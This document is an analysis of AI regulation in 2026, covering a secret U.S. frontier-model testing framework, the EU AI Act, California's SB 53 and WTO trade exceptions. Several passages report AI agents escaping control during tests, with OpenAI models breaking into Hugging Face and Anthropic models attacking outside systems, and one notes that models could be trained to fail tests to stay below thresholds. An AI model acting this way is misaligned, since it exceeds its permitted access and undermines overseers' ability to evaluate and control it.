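The White House reportedly briefed leading AI developers before Trump signed the order, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

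A developer that hasn't seen the rules cannot tell whether its next model will need a review or what the review will require. Under the leaked terms, the model would have to stay in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Preparing for this could be expensive. A large developer probably has such facilities already, but a small one might need months to build them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reports a concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

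On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench them and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative organisation Americans for Prosperity. Their concern is reasonable, though there is no public example yet of a smaller developer losing business because of the framework, and many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside it.

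Allied governments know as little about the framework as small developers do. Companies at the August meeting could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose testers had to wait for new models in September at the White House's request.

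### A licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Its main evidence is the sequence of events. Two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly. The Center, a liberal think tank, concludes that developers now need the president's approval to release a frontier model. The criticism extends beyond Trump's usual opponents. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

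The clause against licensing protects developers less than it appears to. It only prevents one section of the order from being read as authorising a licence, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under existing law, including export law. The Center calls the June export order a stark contradiction of the clause. That export order did contradict the promise of a voluntary scheme, but it was consistent with the clause's wording.

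Developers can still legally refuse to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the scheme's coverage. Leicht doubts that any would take the risk. He thinks officials who see a model first will realise they can intervene, and may do so by prolonging the tests or postponing a phone call instead of openly forbidding a release.

An informal licence can be worse for a developer than a formal one. An applicant for a formal licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal. The order offers none of these protections and states that it creates no enforceable right against the government. If officials merely ask a developer to wait, a court may have no decision to review.

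The argument still depends heavily on two episodes in June and July, before the framework was complete. The framework may have made the government's role more predictable, or it may have formalized the pressure. The Center also imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the 28 withheld messages would show whom officials have chosen for early access.

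### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model on the answers, or train it to fail so that it stayed below the threshold. Some tests may use unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. A hostile state could also learn from the tests what the NSA finds difficult, which would reveal something about the agency's methods.

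The reasons for hiding the threshold are weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could keep its model just below it, as Morrison Foerster expected some to do with the computing threshold in Biden's order. But Executive Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers. The companies with the most to gain from gaming the threshold are therefore also the most likely to learn roughly where it is, and secrecy mainly disadvantages everyone else.

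| Part of the scheme | Best reason to hide it | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train for them, and attackers could copy them | The kinds of skill tested, with examples that use repaired flaws |
| Threshold | Developers could stop just short of it | A general description of the attacks that worry officials |
| Names of trusted partners | Spies could target them, and customer lists are confidential | The criteria for choosing them, and how many there are |
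| Review procedure | Details of storage could help a thief | Everything else, including deadlines and who decides |
| Legal authority | None that is obvious | The whole explanation |

According to The Daily Signal, the administration's defenders have given two reasons for not publishing the framework: national security and that it is still evolving. The second reason is poor, because agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

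The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed in July that testers can publish their methods and scores. The NSA may need harder tests with more sensitive material, but it could describe them in the same detail.

Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems will hold sensitive details about many models, which makes them a target for attackers. In an August letter, five U.S. senators argued that customers who fear a "black-box" process might turn to Chinese models, which bring risks of censorship and spying. If the tests are poor, few people can notice. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of standards it has never seen.

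### Dangers below a cyber threshold

Under the order, only a model's cyber capability determines whether it is covered. Biden's order had addressed a broader list of dangers. The narrower test is odd because officials were also worried about biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* described growing concern in Washington in June 2026 that models such as Mythos could help people make them.

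A model trained for biology might be excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers, so it could score below the threshold and never become a covered model. Leicht expects this problem to grow because developers are using the methods that made models good at programming to improve them in the life sciences. The threshold would also miss a model that helps a fraudster write convincing messages or gives bad medical advice, though few people would expect the NSA to look for either.

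The gap is smaller for general-purpose models. The best ones tend to be good at many tasks, so a model that is dangerous in biology will often score high enough on a cyber test to be covered. Officials could then test it for other dangers. The leaked definition refers to "national security risks" in general, which may mean they do, but outsiders can't tell because the framework is unpublished.

Loss of control is harder to address under the framework because it can occur before anyone plans a release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had attacked outside systems three times. In August, officials reportedly encouraged developers to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late review lets officials see nearly the same product that customers will get, but it cannot prevent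 an accident during the developer's own tests.

The NSA's other work may also influence what it treats as dangerous. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use a capability that it would fear in a criminal's hands. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that both judges a model and wants to use it is in a similar position to the old Atomic Energy Commission.

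### Ways to open the scheme

Publishing the procedure would be the simplest remedy. Trump could do it without new legislation and without releasing any test tasks, and the coalition of 28 groups accepts that some passages might stay secret. After 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly published its experts' reports on reactors but not its weapon designs. Developers would then know what to expect, but the procedure would not show whether the tests are any good, so somebody outside the NSA also needs to see the tests.

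The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

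These assessors would probably catch technical errors, and the published criteria would make favouritism harder. But the assessors would be a weak defence against military capture, since the Pentagon would choose and pay them. The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of its own scientists shows the danger. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors could report their disagreements to Congress.

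Leicht worries that secrecy lets officials dismiss outside experts, and he wants to spread power more widely. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and create a body to investigate AI incidents, like the one that investigates air accidents. He also hopes that private evaluators will become better at testing than the NSA, which would remove a reason for doing everything inside the government. After the Hugging Face breach, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of investigating what went wrong at OpenAI.

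Private evaluators can publish more than the NSA, but they know less about what hostile states are planning. A civilian agency such as CAISI could offer both openness and access to that knowledge by leading the scheme and asking the NSA for secret tests when needed. CAISI already tests models for dangers other than cyberattacks. But civilian control alone would not guarantee openness, since the Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and still secretive, and CAISI can also test in secret.

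The order requires no reports to Congress. Five senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask in August how the government judges a model's risks (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's committee routinely handles secret programmes, so the need to protect classified information does not explain why he had to write a public letter. A regular report with a classified annex would let legislators question the threshold without revealing it to attackers, but it would help only if their staff knew enough about AI to ask good questions.

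Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give outside evaluators a formal role. Leicht considers it the best proposal in the current Congress.
- Warner's package of bills, announced on 21 July, includes safety tests before release, as Settra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026*, reports.
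- A 2025 bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The 2025 bill has the advantage of a public threshold, which officials could change only with Congress's approval. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and the Energy Department also makes nuclear weapons, so it is not a purely civilian regulator. None of these bills appears to have become law.

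A statute would probably turn the voluntary scheme into a licensing requirement or something close to it. Developers might still be better off, because a law could give them published criteria and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Leicht would accept an imperfect law to get one soon. He fears that if Congress waits for a crisis, it will give the executive even more power, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

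## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: safety rules on other grounds

While Congress considers bills on testing frontier models, the European Union and California already have AI safety laws. The EU AI Act is a market regulation, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is part of the state's business code. Officials have struggled to apply either law to the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

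### A market law that leaves out the military

The EU can pass a law only if its treaties give it the power. The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that businesses can trade across its internal market. Without the Act, a developer might have had to satisfy 27 national AI laws. Article 114 also requires the European Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety and consumer protection in the laws it drafts.

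EU courts enforce the limits of this power. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between member countries. American judges, by contrast, did not examine whether foreign steel threatened national security.

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. A face recognition system built for an army is exempt, but it loses the exemption if the police start using it to investigate ordinary crimes. A general-purpose model sold to everyone is still covered if an army buys it. Because the Act excludes military uses, it would not have settled whether the Pentagon could use Claude in autonomous weapons.

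### Duties on the largest models

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The definition of systemic risk covers serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

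- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its flaws;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Developers who follow it must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Security agencies also study most of these risks, so a market law can cover many of their concerns. The code also sets reporting deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

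Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is public, unlike the American testing framework, so a small developer can read it before deciding whether to sign.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office had no power to enforce the duties until a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Officials can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide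 turnover or €15 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The escaped agents were a harder case for the office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

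*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. By comparison, the US Commerce Department took three days to shut down two Claude models, though without a published standard.

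The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute it. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 mentions risks from a model's *development*, so a developer that sells a model in Europe should have assessed what could go wrong in its laboratory. This argument is weaker for a model the developer has never put on sale.

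The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point. The EU has also postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, until December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

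### California's disclosure law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. The governor's public reason for signing it was to "both boost innovation and protect public safety" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

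Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights from theft. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The American framework largely misses this internal use because its tests take place shortly before release.

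SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for how safe a model must be, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. A company could respond by promising less. Each penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it.

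SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The definition excludes discrimination and ordinary fraud. Justifying rules on public safety grounds therefore led to a broad definition of harm in Europe but not in California.

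Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state concluded that the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Requiring casualties gives officials little chance to learn from near misses, which Ortega's proposed reporting regime would include.

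SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger by chance may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way.

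### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but as of late 2026 it had not removed SB 53. The House passed a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to draft a national law that would override the state ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he still needs Congress or the courts to do that.

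A national security argument could help the federal government challenge state AI rules. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. The federal government might similarly argue that a state rule on frontier models interferes with defence policy. SB 53 reduces the conflict by excluding risks from lawful federal activity. California can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and unpublished.

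SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as common to all three laws. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator proposed going further with a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

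### The general exceptions

Neither law openly favours domestic developers, so neither obviously needs a defence at the WTO, but a particular enforcement decision might need one. For example, the Commission could order an American developer to withdraw a model from Europe, and the United States could complain that this breaks the EU's commitments on trade in services.

The EU could invoke the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT for goods and Article XIV of the GATS for services. Both allow measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, or public morals. The GATS exception also covers public order, but only when there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. To use either exception, the EU would have to pass three tests.

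1. **Purpose.** The order must really serve one of the listed aims.
2. **Necessity.** The panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the order contributes to it and how much trade it restricts. The United States could then propose a milder alternative, such as a new classifier like the one Anthropic built for Fable 5. The EU would have to show that this was not reasonably available or would protect people less well.
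3. **Fair application.** The EU must not discriminate without good reason between countries in the same situation, or use safety as a disguise for protection. If the French developer Mistral had a model with the same fault, the EU would have to treat it the same way.

The United States failed the last test in a dispute with Antigua over internet gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that American bans on remote betting were necessary to protect public morals. But another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that the bans applied equally to foreign and American companies. A government that switches off foreign models while exempting domestic ones could lose for the same reason.

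### Asbestos and disputed science

Experts disagree about the gravest risks from AI, but *EC – Asbestos*, a case that Canada brought against the European Communities, suggests that such disagreement need not defeat a defence based on protecting human life. France banned asbestos from 1997, and Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile asbestos, argued that people could use chrysotile safely with proper precautions.

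The Appellate Body ruled for France in 2001. It held that each member may choose its own level of health protection, and France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease. "Controlled use" was not a real alternative because it would leave some risk, especially for building workers and people doing repairs at home. The judges also said that a government need not quantify the risk, and may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" instead of the majority scientific view.

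This helps a government that acts on a serious minority warning about AI. However, the evidence against asbestos was overwhelming, so the remark about minority opinion had little effect on the outcome. Doctors had decades of records of cancer deaths, whereas nobody can point to deaths from an AI that escaped human control. A panel might ask whether the experts had tested their claims or were only speculating. Published evaluations, such as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, would be much better evidence than a test whose results the government refuses to share.

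### The failed public morals defence

On 30 January 2026 a WTO panel rejected an American attempt to use the public morals exception. China had challenged clean energy tax credits that paid a bonus to projects built with American materials, with all steel and iron required to be American. According to Zhou, in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, the United States admitted that the bonuses broke trade rules but argued that, by reducing dependence on China, they protected public morals, which it described as Americans' objections to unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion.

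The panel accepted that forced labour and theft offend public morals in the United States, and that a moral norm can have an economic side. But it found that American laws against unfair competition did not cover all of the Chinese conduct at issue, and that the United States had not explained what its norm against coercion covered. It also noted that the United States was subsidising its own industries while calling similar Chinese behaviour immoral.

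The defence failed because the credits were not designed to protect morals. Their text and official explanations referred to economic and security concerns, and a company could earn the bonus by buying American steel for purely financial reasons. The panel therefore did not need to fully assess whether the credits were necessary and fairly applied. It recommended that the United States withdraw the measures by 1 October, but the United States appealed in February to the Appellate Body, which has no members, as Kanth reported.

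This ruling makes it harder to change the justification for an AI rule after a complaint is filed. Shang and Du thought a government might defend AI sanctions as protecting public morals. If ministers had announced those sanctions as a way to beat a rival or protect national security, a panel could cite their statements against that defense. A government that expects to rely on the general exceptions should write the safety purpose into the rule from the start.

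### Technical barriers to trade

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade matters for AI inside products such as cars and medical devices. Article 2.2 lists legitimate aims for mandatory product requirements, including "national security requirements" and the protection of human health or safety. A panel judging whether a rule restricts trade more than necessary considers the risks of not meeting the rule's aim.

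National security therefore gets no special treatment under Article 2.2. A government has to meet the same necessity test whether it says that a robot's software could injure people or that it could help a foreign spy. The government could still try to invoke the security exception, which has a looser test but applies in fewer circumstances.

| | Security exception | General exceptions | Technical barriers agreement |
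|---|---|---|---|
| Covers services? | Yes, in the GATS | Yes, in the GATS | No |
| Which aims count? | Essential security, in listed circumstances | Listed aims, such as life and health | An open list, including safety and security |
| Can a milder alternative defeat the rule? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does unfair discrimination defeat the rule? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |

The agreement also presumes that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the listed aims and is based on a relevant international standard. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) counts 31 published AI standards from the main international committee and 36 in preparation. Governments already discuss one another's AI rules in the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, often before the rules are final, which gives foreign developers a chance to object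 early. However, it is unsettled how far the agreement covers AI.

### Slow laws and lost provisions

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. By comparison, the Commerce Department sent out the survey under Biden's order 88 days after he signed it. The first draft of the Act did not address models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released during the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the developers of these models, partly to protect European companies. Parliament kept binding duties, and the final compromise put the heaviest ones on the largest models.

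California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, in September 2024 after eight of the state's members of Congress opposed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, while the final law only requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. Newsom signed bills on independent audits in 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

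Lobbying can influence security rules too, as the reported shortening of Executive Order 14409's review period from 90 days to 30 suggests. But legislators publish successive drafts that anyone can compare, while the White House has withheld its drafts. Statutes also last longer than executive orders. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, but a governor or Commission president who wanted to change SB 53 or the AI Act would have to persuade a legislature.

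### American pressure on EU rules

The United States has threatened tariffs in response to European digital rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider duties on countries whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. That November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower duties on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules, so the United States was using tariffs imposed on national security grounds to bargain over market regulation.

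Most of this pressure concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act. The EU did delay the Act's high-risk rules, but European companies had asked for a delay as well, and the technical standards companies needed were late. The EU did not delay the duties on the largest models. It is therefore hard to say how much the American threats achieved.

Calling the Act a security measure would probably not have helped, because the United States was objecting to costs for its companies and threatening tariffs instead of going to the WTO. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement through the G7, G20 and United Nations after the American midterm elections in November 2026. It can at least show those governments a published law as a starting point.

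### Secret threats and public rights

Civilian regulators have less access to secret intelligence than the National Security Agency (NSA), so they know less about what foreign attackers are doing. The EU has no spy agency of its own, and member states decide what to share with Brussels. If the NSA learns that a hostile state has found a way around a model's safeguards, the AI Office may not hear about it. California is slightly better placed, because developers file their reports through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre (described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

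Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. An open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It urged the EU to learn to check claims about computing power and test results. More staff would help regulators check these claims but would not give them foreign intelligence.

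In exchange, outsiders can see and contest much more. A developer fined by the EU can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In California, the attorney general must prove a violation in court before collecting a penalty. A company that publishes its safety framework may black out passages to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must normally describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

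Civilian rules still involve secrecy. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Those totals may be uninformative if events like the Hugging Face breach fall below the reporting threshold.

People affected by AI have more rights under the EU AI Act than under SB 53. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation by a developer it supervises, and the developer's staff can use a confidential whistleblower channel. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a large part in a decision that seriously affects them, such as a refusal of credit, but this right will probably have little effect until the delayed high-risk rules apply in December 2027. SB 53 lets a whistleblower sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can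 seek penalties from a developer that breaks its safety promises.
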